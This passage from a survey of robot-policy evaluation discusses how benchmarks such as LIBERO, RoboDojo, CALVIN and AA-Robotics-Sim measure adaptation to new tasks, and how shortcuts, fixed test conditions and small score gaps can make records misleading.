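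Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Seven factors that are each either changed or unchanged already make 128 conditions, before anyone considers how large each change should be. Yang and colleagues offer another approach, which is to vary the settings at random and estimate which ones go with success. If θ stands for the settings of an episode, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) · p(θ)

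When the researchers test all settings equally often, the settings most common among successful episodes are those in which the policy is most reliable. A neural network uses the recorded episodes to estimate how settings are distributed among the successes. In RoboLab, this distribution peaked with the wrist camera close to its normal position and with objects about half a metre from the robot. The method can in principle reveal interactions between the camera, lighting and object positions, because θ can include all three, but Yang and colleagues analysed camera shifts and object positions in separate experiments.

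## Adapting to tasks the agent has not been trained on

A household robot will eventually get a request it was not trained to handle. For example, a robot that has learned to pour water, load laundry and wipe tables might be asked to water the plants. Adapting means doing such a task either immediately or after limited practice. This is difficult to test because testers have to decide what counts as a new task and how much help the robot may have beforehand.

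### What makes a task new

Suppose a robot has learned to open a drawer, to put a bowl on a plate, and to move dark clothes from a basket into a washing machine. If its owner says "pop the bowl on the plate", only the words are new. Putting the bowl in the drawer is a new combination of familiar steps. Loading the white clothes is a new goal, and unscrewing the cap of a detergent bottle needs a new motion.

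Suppose every basket contains one dark shirt and one white shirt of the same cut, and the two swap places at random. A robot that has learned to load the dark shirt has already reached for both places, gripped the same fabric and filled the same drum, so loading the white shirt changes only the goal. If the owner asks for the white shirt and the robot loads the dark one, more practice at grasping won't help. Policies in LIBERO-Plus usually made the same kind of mistake when the target changed from alphabet soup to butter. The detergent cap poses the opposite problem, since a robot could know that the cap has to come off and still be unable to turn it.

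A score on "new tasks" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them require new motions. Its meaning also depends on the type of agent. Few household goals are new to a general model, but it may never have controlled the robot arm. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has been trained on the movements, but usually for a limited set of goals.

### Four amounts of help

An agent may succeed at a new task on its first attempt, given only the instruction. It may need a few examples, which a general model can take as input without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. It may need to practice, making its own attempts and saving notes or code for later. Or its developers may have to retrain it, which changes the weights and often takes many demonstrations. A policy that needs 200 demonstrations of every new task might suit a factory where the job rarely changes, but it would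 be little use to someone who needs a new household task done the same day.

Retraining can also make a policy worse at tasks it learned earlier. LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark, tests for this by having a policy learn tasks one after another. *Forward transfer* is the average success rate on a new task at regular checkpoints during training on it, so a policy that learns faster scores higher. *Forgetting* is the average drop in success rate on an old task, measured after the policy learns each later task.

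A robot might learn to open a drawer, then to put a bowl in it, then to turn on a stove. If it succeeds in 0%, 20%, 50%, 70% and 70% of attempts at five checkpoints during the bowl training, its forward transfer on that task is the average, 42%. A policy with success rates of 30%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 70% would end at the same level but have a forward transfer of 60%. If the robot can open the drawer in 80% of attempts just after learning to, 60% after the bowl task and 40% after the stove task, the two later rates are 20 and 40 points below the first, so its forgetting averages 30 points.

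Despite its name, the forward transfer score does not show whether earlier tasks helped the policy learn later ones. A policy that learns everything quickly from scratch would score well even if learning the drawer task had not helped it learn the bowl task. To show transfer, researchers would have to compare it with an identical policy that learned the bowl task first. Developers who report LIBERO scores today usually train on all the tasks at once, so their scores do not measure transfer from one task to the next.

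In other benchmarks, "unseen" refers to smaller changes. *VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has 100 categories of task, such as hammering a nail, choosing the best poker hand, or working out from a long conversation that somebody would like a cold cola, but its main test for trained policies keeps the task and changes the objects. A policy that has learned to pick apples, bananas, pears and oranges has to pick kiwis or mangos. This is harder than switching to another apple, but it is the same kind of change as in MESA's tests with new object categories.

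VLABench's progress score does help to separate goals from motions:

PS = 0.2 · (n/N) + 0.8 · (m/M)

VLABench scores progress as 0.2(n/N) + 0.8(m/M), where the robot has correctly chosen n of the N target objects and containers and completed m of the M steps. A robot that chooses the right fruit and the right plate but completes none of four steps scores 0.2. If it also completes two steps, it scores 0.6. Reporting the two fractions separately would be more informative, because the combined score doesn't show which one was low. The vision-language-action models tested in VLABench did poorly, but they date from 2024 or earlier.

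### General models against trained policies

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes tests in which several language models controlled simulated and real robots. The models completed at most 5.5% of attempts at 40 LIBERO tasks. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra came first on RoboDojo, ahead of 40 trained policies.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that test entirely in simulation, with 50 episodes of each of the 42 tasks. They used real robots only to diagnose failures. Astra chose target positions for the robot's hands, and ordinary software with no learned skills turned them into joint movements. The table compares the percentage of episodes completed by Astra and by the two best trained policies.

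| RoboDojo task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

The open-ended group matters most for adaptation because it provides no demonstrations of its tasks, as the Joint Research Team (2026) notes in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* Astra completed 31% of these episodes, while none of the top nine trained policies completed more than 4.3%. Astra's first place overall also depends on this group, since DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4% if only the other four groups were averaged. The ranking is therefore better evidence that Astra can take on tasks it was not trained on than that it handles objects better than a trained policy.

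Individual tasks show the same division. In an equation task, Astra placed the correct missing symbol in 40% of episodes, and no trained policy ever did. In a mahjong task, the best policy succeeded in 90% of episodes and Astra in none, although a recording shows Astra choosing the correct tile. Astra built a tower in 2% of episodes, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one episode it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next.

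The agents did not receive the same information. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a "recipe" for each task, taken from RoboDojo's documentation, which described the task and its scoring stages. They took the trained policies' scores from the leaderboard and did not rerun those policies with the recipes. It is unclear how much a recipe would have helped a VLA, but for an open-ended request, a description of the scoring stages could be a real advantage. The recipes cannot fully explain the language models' results, since GPT-5.5 received them too and completed only 0.9% of episodes.

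Other researchers soon tested Astra in the same role. *JustRUA* (2026) lists several such studies, including NVIDIA's *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, in which the model outputs several movements at a time. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, compared Astra with trained policies on five simulated benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Trained policy (%) |
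|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 26.9 | 19.3 (DM0.5) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 76.0 | 66.8 (OpenWAM-α) |
| UniVTAC, with touch sensors | 72.5 | 62.9 (FTP-1) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 83.5 | 85.5 (starVLA-π) |
| RoboCasa GR1, with fingered hands | 19.0 | 60.5 (OpenWAM-α) |

The paper calls these results zero-shot, meaning without task-specific training, but Astra's input included a few demonstrations of the tasks. The 76% score is also not the highest on RoboTwin. Two of the policies that Song and colleagues re-scored had originally scored over 93%, though perhaps under different settings.

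The same researchers built LIBERO-GeoMotion to test new motions with familiar objects. It uses LIBERO's objects and simple goals, but the robot has to align objects precisely or turn and move them at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without demonstrations. The tasks were easy to understand, so the low score suggests that Astra struggled with the movements.

A one-sentence hint is sometimes enough for a model to complete a task it has just failed. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes a RoboColiseum test in which a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both arms. The model could evidently make the movement but hadn't chosen it. A tester who counts only first attempts would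 record a failure, even though the robot's owner might be happy to give the hint.

Results on memory tasks conflict. DM0.5 beat Astra on those in RoboDojo, but *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 92.1% of 800 episodes on RoboMME, another set of memory tasks, compared with 60.8% for the highest-scoring trained policy on its leaderboard. The systems differ in how they control the robot as well as in how they learned, so neither result shows that one kind of agent remembers better.

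Astra's weakness at precise work may no longer be typical of language models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold, and language models took first and second place in the company's overall index. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the best VLA on RoboColiseum's precision tasks fits this trend.

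### What examples add

Zhou and colleagues also tested which kinds of example help Astra. They chose five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks and ran 50 episodes with each kind of example. The examples showed the same task in a scene that differed in some way.

| Example in the model's input | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| First and last images | 46 |
| Series of images | 64 |
| Written steps | 78 |
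| Images and recorded movements | 82 |
| Images, written steps and recorded movements | 86 |

Images alone gave no benefit, perhaps because they show what happened but not how the arm moved. In one task, Astra kept reaching for a mug from above, where a microwave's open door blocked the arm. When given recorded movements, it turned the arm and succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues found no such gain on RoboDojo. They gave Astra one example of a task in a different layout, either as images with hand positions or as a written description, and compared 340 episodes across 34 tasks with the same episodes without an example. Overall success was lower with the example. The two studies used different tasks and forms of example, so it is hard to say why they disagree. *VICTR* (2026), which presents a way for VLAs to learn from examples, reports that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.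 It suggests that Astra might benefit more from its own attempts, with feedback on whether they succeeded.

The Joint Research Team gave Astra far more to study. Before the test, the model reviewed the available demonstrations of a task and compiled a package of notes, reference movements, images and small programs. The researchers then froze the package, and every test episode began in a new session with only the package carried over. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, Astra reached 81.9% with a package and ten times the usual number of steps.

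The benefit shrank as the test tasks moved away from the demonstrations. For RoboDojo's open-ended group, Astra had to rely on a package compiled from the other four groups. The open-ended group had been Astra's second-best in the September test without demonstrations, but it now became its weakest. The packages therefore raised scores most on tasks that had already been demonstrated, much as extra training in LIBERO-Plus helped most with the changes it covered. A robot that has studied a task this way has adapted to it, but its score doesn't predict how it would handle a task without demonstrations.

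General models can also borrow a trained policy's skills. The Joint Research Team let π0.5 propose movements on RoboDojo and had Astra accept, change or reject them:

| System | Success on RoboDojo (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unsupervised | 5.8 |
| Astra alone | 15.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8 |
| Astra alone, with package | 29.7 |
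| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with package | 54.2 |

The second system did slightly worse than π0.5 alone, so π0.5 lacked more than goals. It could not reliably turn a correct subgoal into movement, and Astra had to supervise the movements as well. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team also reports a useful combination of Astra and π0.5, which completed 48% of a subset of RoboDojo.

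### Five practice episodes with a humanoid

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests practice more directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published the benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, on 25 November. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models work as coding agents that can write and run programs to move the robot.

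For each task, a model first gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it writes, which can contain notes, code or descriptions of skills. The model then attempts ten new scenes, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. The room, lighting, layout and task details differ in every scene.

| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
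| Chess | The board shows checkmate in one move, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart, and the hand is open |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
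| Water plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

A success earns 100 points and a failure can earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and completed 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and completed 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 and completed 41. Failed episodes therefore averaged about 26 points for Astra, 25 for Fable and 22 for Sol, so Astra led mainly because it finished more tasks.

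All the models completed every navigation episode, and most played the whole melody on the piano in most episodes. Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Navigation and those three tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. Across all models, only five dishes reached the rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the machine.

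The design has clear strengths as a test of adaptation. The melody and the chess puzzle change, so a model cannot save the answer during practice and reuse it later. Everything the model carries over is in files that a person can read. Five episodes is a realistic amount of practice to expect from a busy owner, although practice in a real home would also require the owner to supply the dishes.

The score still reflects both how well the model adapts and what it knew beforehand. A model does not learn chess or addition in five episodes, and one that already controlled the robot well could score highly without writing anything in its notebook. The ten final scenes also repeat a task the model has just practised, so they test generalisation only within that task. A high score on the abacus doesn't show that the model could operate a cash register.

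One way to isolate the effect of practice is to run the same model on the same ten scenes with and without its files. A rise from 68 without the files to 71 with them would mean practice explained little of the score, while a rise from 40 to 71 would be strong evidence of learning. A stricter test would give the model its notes from nine tasks and have it attempt the tenth. That would show whether it had learned something about the robot's body that it could use on other tasks, which is the question behind LIBERO's forward transfer metric.

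The laundry result is hard to interpret for another reason. Every model presumably understood the goal, but none learned the movement in five episodes. This could be a limit of the models, but simulated fingers often grip simulated cloth badly, and three-fingered hands may be poorly suited to the job. Having a person operate the same hands in the same scene could help identify the cause.

### Unlimited tasks and the Tong test

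Any fixed list of tasks becomes familiar once developers start to prepare for it. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues for generating new tasks without end. Its proposed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, would place AI systems in a virtual world with physical objects and other agents, and sort them into five levels.

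Peng and colleagues argue that mastering a fixed number of tasks cannot make an AI system count as general. If 100 tasks are not enough, 101 cannot be enough either, and the same goes for any other number. People can do an unlimited range of tasks that nobody defined in advance, so a test of general intelligence must be able to generate an unlimited range too.

A finite test can give good evidence that a system is general, even if there is no exact number of tasks at which it becomes general. Heaps of sand exist in the same way, though adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. A music examiner can tell whether a pianist reads music by choosing two or three pieces that the pianist has never seen and couldn't predict.

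The proposal's own definition of a task shows how little infinity guarantees. A task is a pair of sets,

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

where each φ contains all the states of the world in which certain features have certain values. BDDL's sets of starting and final states follow a similar idea. One feature might be how full a cup is. A target of 40% and a target of 41% then define two tasks, and there are infinitely many more between them, all with much the same movement.

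More distinctively, Peng and colleagues propose that the agent should sometimes set its own goal. They imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilled coffee. Without an instruction, the robot has to use a set of values to judge what needs doing. This is a different kind of novelty from another arrangement of cups. It is also harder to score, because somebody has to decide what the robot ought to have done, and reasonable people might disagree about how it should respond to the baby.

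Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, objects to a single decisive test. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), he calls the test "fairly reasonable" but says it measures "human-capable AGI", not general intelligence as such. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, on which different systems will do well or badly, and doubts that anyone can measure it like temperature. He would still use such tests to evaluate unfinished systems. His objection also applies to robot benchmarks. The 22.5% reported on RoboDojo is an average of scores ranging from 4% to 39%, and the five levels of the Tong test could hide similar differences.

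### How new a generated task is

Several of the same researchers built a platform for general-purpose agents. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 indoor scenes and a virtual city, with tasks that range from navigating a building to cooperating with people. A program creates more indoor scenes by splitting existing homes into rooms and joining them at the door frames in new arrangements. It then shifts movable objects and swaps some for others of the same kind. Professional designers remove or correct results that make no sense.

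This produces new places to do a task, which is useful for testing within-task generalisation, but it doesn't produce new goals or motions. Sun and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work, writing that task generation for 3D environments has mostly been limited to changes in scenes, objects or layouts.

A generator can also combine goal conditions. With 30 movable objects and 10 places to put them, there are 300 goals that involve one object, 43,500 that involve two, and over four million that involve three. No developer could collect demonstrations of them all, so many would be new combinations, and a policy that had only memorised its training tasks would fail most of them. But these goals only require moving objects, so a robot that could pick up anything and put it anywhere might complete them all without having other skills, such as turning a screw.

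Tasks that require new motions are harder to generate because they need objects that work in new ways. For a bottle with a hinged or screw-on cap, a developer has to model the hinge or thread and write a rule for when the bottle counts as open. Mistakes are likely, given how many defects Song and colleagues found in the success checks of established benchmarks. Developers could run the same kind of automated audit on a sample of generated tasks, but they couldn't audit every task if the supply were endless.

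A task generator also becomes a weaker test of adaptation once it is public, because developers can train on millions of its tasks. Each test task may still be new, but it comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Keeping the test tasks secret does not solve this if developers know the generator. Testers would have to hold back something larger, such as a whole class of mechanisms.

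The Joint Research Team proposes to start from what people need instead of what current robots can do. In its prototype benchmark, people state requests in their own words, and agents have to learn during the task without demonstrations. In these tests, Astra struggled to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate and where to place its body to use them. It also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator door open.

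## High scores without the ability, and score gaps that may be chance

Developers usually test a robot policy on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected published results for more than 500 models and found that 81% had been tested on only one benchmark. Those models have no second score that could reveal a weakness in the benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues audited five widely reported benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. They looked for scores that a policy can reach without the ability being tested, gains that may be chance, policies that fit the particular conditions of the test, and scores that depend mostly on where the training data came from.

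### A policy that cannot read

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters. It combines DINOv2, an existing image-recognition network, with a small network that turns DINOv2's output into movements. The policy had no large-scale robot training and, except on SimplerEnv, could not process words.

The policy doesn't need words because LIBERO takes its instructions from a fixed public list, with ten per suite. The researchers numbered the instructions, and the policy learned an embedding, a short list of values, for each number. When the test supplies "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", the program looks up the task number and gives the policy the matching embedding. The embedding starts out random, so it contains nothing about soup or baskets. It only identifies one of ten trained tasks, much like the learned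 codes in the winning BEHAVIOR policy of 2025. If someone worded the request differently, the lookup would find no match.

The table compares this small policy with the best published result. CALVIN's scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and the others are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0 | 99.8 |
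| LIBERO Object | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| CALVIN, new scene | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4 | 96.1 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 79.2 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0 | 97.9 |

The small policy nearly matched the record on three of LIBERO's four suites. On CALVIN it beat RoboFlamingo, a well-known policy with 3 billion parameters, but not the best recent ones. It did badly on RoboCasa. On SimplerEnv, where the training instructions don't come from a short list, the researchers added a text encoder, but the policy still failed every episode.

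The LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the policy during training and reported the one that did best on the test. They acknowledge that this is selection on the test set. The last saved version averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the reported one, and came within a point of the record only on the Object suite. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so any other team could select a policy this way.

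A policy that cannot read still scores as high as 95.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high LIBERO score is not, by itself, evidence of general manipulation ability. The leading policies may still have that ability, just as someone who memorised a driving test, in their comparison, may still be able to drive. Results from other systems partly support this conclusion. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that three VLAs (VLA-0, VLA-Adapter and SimVLA) reach similar LIBERO scores without any robot pretraining, so the benchmark cannot show what such pretraining adds.

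The low scores on RoboTwin and RoboCasa are weaker evidence because they rule out only this shortcut. For example, a policy could still pass RoboTwin's original bell task by stopping above the bell.

### What the picture gives away

The lookup works because a LIBERO policy needs to know little more than which task it faces. As the LIBERO-Plus tests suggested, the camera image is sometimes enough for that. Let H(ℓ | v) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction ℓ once the policy has the image v. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so if they are equally common,

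H(ℓ | v) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

If every task had its own recognisable scene, H(ℓ | v), the conditional entropy of the instruction ℓ given the visual input v, would be zero. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this entropy is extremely small in LIBERO's training data, which encourages policies to ignore language.

Tests with useless instructions mostly fit this account, except for the blank-instruction test by Fei and colleagues. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction, π0 still succeeded in 43.4% of Object episodes and 29.2% of Spatial episodes, but in only 2.2% of Goal episodes. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61% to 64% of Spatial episodes with unreadable instructions, but in the Goal scene it defaulted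 to one task, such as turning on the stove.

The task number can also reveal where the object is. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared LIBERO's task files with the 50 starting states stored for each task. The files for the Object suite allow the target to start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm region. In the stored states, its position never varies by more than 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks it doesn't vary at all.

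Allada and colleagues tested whether this matters using an ordinary controller with no learned skills. It received no image or instruction and reached for the target's average stored position. On one task it succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes, but in only 10 when the researchers placed the target throughout the declared region. It succeeded in all 30 when it was given the true position, so the new positions were not too difficult. The experiment covers a single task, and the researchers do not claim that any trained policy works this way.

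### Three more successes in 500

Suppose the previous best policy on a LIBERO suite scored 97.0% and a new one scores 97.6%. A suite has 500 episodes (ten tasks with 50 starting states each), so the new policy succeeded in 488 episodes and the old one in 485. A difference of three episodes could easily be due to chance.

A paired test compares the policies episode by episode, from the same starting states. Episodes in which both succeed or both fail give no reason to prefer either policy. Suppose only the new policy succeeds in a episodes and only the old one succeeds in b. If the policies were equally good, each of these n = a + b disagreements would be like a coin toss. The exact one-sided sign test calculates the chance of at least a heads in n tosses:

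p = [C(n, a) + C(n, a + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. If the policies disagree in three episodes and all three favour the new one, p = 1/8 = 0.125, well above the usual limit of 0.05. With five out of five, p = 1/32 = 0.031, which is significant.

Most papers publish only the total score, which doesn't show how many episodes only the new policy completed and how many only the old one completed. A rise from 97.0% to 98.0% over 500 episodes is a net gain of five. If the new policy completed five episodes that the old one had failed and failed none that the old one had completed, p = 0.031. If it completed all 15 that the old one had failed but failed ten that the old one had completed, p = 0.21, though the published scores would be the same.

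Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out what the totals alone can prove. They used an approximate paired test, the Wald test, which compares the gain with its expected random variation:

Z = L / √[Q · S/(S − 1)]

L is the gain in episodes and S is the number of episodes per task, here 50. Q measures how much the episode-by-episode differences vary within each task. A gain is significant at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645.

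Q is unknown without the individual results, but the totals limit its range. A gain below the threshold set by the smallest possible Q cannot be significant, and a gain above the threshold set by the largest possible Q must be. For a gain between the two thresholds, the published scores are not enough to tell whether it is significant.

For a previous best of 97.0% on 500 episodes, the formulas give thresholds of three and eight episodes. A gain below three is never significant, a gain of eight or more always is, and a gain in between is inconclusive. These thresholds are lenient because the Wald test is unreliable with so few disagreements. If there are three disagreements and all favor the new agent, the Wald test gives a significant result (Z of at least 1.73), but the exact test gives p = 0.125. The exact test would raise the thresholds to five and nine.

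By the audit's thresholds, these shares of claimed records were provably significant:

| Benchmark | Provably significant (%) |
|---|---|
| LIBERO (three suites) | 19.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7 |
| RoboCasa | 53.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7 |

Many of the other 80% of LIBERO records may still be real improvements whose developers didn't publish enough detail to prove it. RoboCasa and RoboTwin do better partly because fewer teams have reported results on them, so successive records are further apart.

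The leading scores on LIBERO also leave almost no room for improvement. If a policy succeeds in 496 of 500 episodes, a later policy can fix at most four failures, and fixing all four gives only p = 0.0625. No later policy could therefore beat it significantly in a single run of the test. The best published scores on Spatial, Object and Goal are all higher than 496 out of 500. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six more typical models and found that their averages were also close together, between 96.5% and 98.1%.

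### What individual results can prove

Paired results can establish much smaller gains if there are enough of them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares two policies on 2,000 LIBERO starting states with three runs of each. The new policy's failure rate was 0.47 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.82. On RoboTwin, the new method did better in 19 episodes and worse in eight, which gives a two-sided p of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The LIBERO interval does not account for luck in training, and the same method might produce a better or worse policy if the developers trained it again.

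Whether a score gap is statistically significant can also depend on how success is measured. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compares a standard and a faster version of a policy called FLOWER on 1,000 CALVIN chains of five tasks. The standard version completed 78.5% of the chains and the faster one 75.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the average number of tasks completed per chain, 4.51 against 4.43, did differ significantly, because it also includes tasks completed in chains that the policy didn't finish.

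Pairing works best if both policies run on the same hardware. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy from identical starting states on computers with different processors. The simulations diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they tried, and in five the divergence changed the camera images and the robot's actions. In one episode, a tiny difference at the first step had changed the image by step 54, the action by step 58 and the recorded result by step 88.

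Even a statistically significant difference can come from evaluation settings rather than ability. Choi and colleagues reran six published policies on LIBERO, and five came within a point of their original scores. But with one wrong setting for the robot's reported position, the policy X-VLA fell from 97.8% to 42%. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found that the number of actions a policy carries out before it receives a new image can also have a large effect. π0.5 scored 85.7% on LIBERO's Object suite with its default of 50 actions and 98.2% with ten. A team that compared its own policy with π0.5 at the default could report a large, highly significant improvement that came mostly from the setting.

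The number of papers also makes it likely that some record scores are due to chance. If all 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 had tested policies no better than the previous best, up to about four would have passed a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

### CALVIN's fixed blocks

In *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks. Its 34 tasks include opening the drawer and lifting the red block. To produce training data, three untrained people wore a headset and played freely with the desk for about 24 hours in total. The researchers then paired 1% of the recordings with written instructions.

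The desk comes in four versions, A to D, which differ in their surfaces and in where the fixtures are placed. In the most common test, developers train a policy on A, B and C and test it on D. The policy attempts 1,000 chains of five instructions, worded in ways not used in training, and each chain ends at the first failure. The policies that Mees and colleagues trained this way in 2021 never completed a chain.

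During training, the blocks can start anywhere within a certain range. In the released test on desk D, they always start in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and left everything else alone:

| Policy | Tasks completed, fixed → new positions | Full chains (%), fixed → new positions |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 → 3.14 | 70.9 → 45.9 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 → 2.50 | 43.1 → 29.6 |
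| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 → 1.87 | 20.9 → 14.5 |

Chains make the drop look larger than it is for a single instruction. If a policy completes each instruction with probability p, the expected number of tasks completed is

p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

A score of 4.17 corresponds to a success rate per instruction (p) of about 0.94, and 3.14 to about 0.85. X-VLA's failure rate per instruction therefore rose from roughly 6% to 15%, which is still a large increase.

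Jiang and colleagues call this creeping overfitting. Developers keep the designs that do well on a benchmark, so over the years policies come to suit its conditions. They point out that later policies lost more tasks, but the losses were similar as a share of the original score (25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo). The results are good evidence that CALVIN's fixed positions inflate all three policies' scores, but much weaker evidence that years of tuning are the reason. Some of the new positions may also be harder for any robot. Testing a controller that knows the blocks' true positions could help show how much this matters, as it did in Allada and colleagues' experiment.

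The policies had not simply memorised the individual test episodes. When Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states for LIBERO with the original generator, the success rates of three policies changed by at most 0.62 points. New chains of instructions for CALVIN changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. New samples from the same narrow range are therefore about as easy as the original ones, so a test needs a wider range to reveal the problem.

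### Inside and outside the training range

LIBERO-Plus also lowers scores by changing the scene, but many of its changes go beyond anything in the training data. A policy that fails under those changes has failed to generalise, though its developer can fairly say it wasn't trained for them. That defence doesn't apply to CALVIN's blocks, because their new positions came from the range the training data covered.

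Ide and colleagues moved the target in LIBERO's Object tasks by 4 to 12 cm, to positions outside the range. They kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible. X-VLA and π0.5 both scored about 98% on the standard test, which gave no reason to choose one over the other. At the new positions, X-VLA succeeded in 22.1% of episodes and π0.5 in 89.5%.

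Further training can make a policy worse without lowering its standard score. After Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded in every standard episode, but its success rate at the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

The line between inside and outside is not always clear. In one SimplerEnv task, the robot stacks a green cube on a yellow one. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies with three changes: they swapped the colours in the instruction, started the cubes on support blocks, or varied the positions of the cubes and arm. Six of the 12 drops were statistically clear. Raising the cubes lowered X-VLA's score from 59.7% to 31.3%, perhaps because a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge.

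The researchers argue that the training data covers all three changes. This is convincing for the colours, since 41 real demonstrations put green on yellow and 30 put yellow on green. For the raised cubes, they point to 282 demonstrations that mention a "tower". But building a tower does not necessarily begin with a cube on a support, so this change may have been partly new to the policies.

### Demonstrations recorded beside the test

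SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation, but its standard training data consists of recordings of a real WidowX robot arm. Because SimplerEnv does not restrict the training data, a developer can avoid this difference by training on simulated data instead. A high score therefore does not necessarily show that a policy can cope with the difference between real and simulated data.

Jiang and colleagues did this on purpose. The test has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting states. For each state, they used a scripted robot to record five successful demonstrations in the simulator, with the objects shifted by up to 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy on each task's 120 demonstrations. Together, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes (94.8%). The reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad training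 on real and simulated data, is 92 successes (95.8%).

A somewhat larger policy of similar design had scored zero after training on the real recordings, so the nearby demonstrations probably account for most of the small policies' success. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the demonstrations specifically to show that a high score was possible, and they do not claim that the small policies are as good as X-VLA. X-VLA may well have achieved its score by generalising, but we cannot tell from the score.

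### Remedies and their limits

Jiang and colleagues could run some of their checks on only a few policies, because most developers don't release both the trained policy and the code that produced its score. They also couldn't compare the benchmark rankings with rankings on a broad set of real tasks, which they consider the ideal test.

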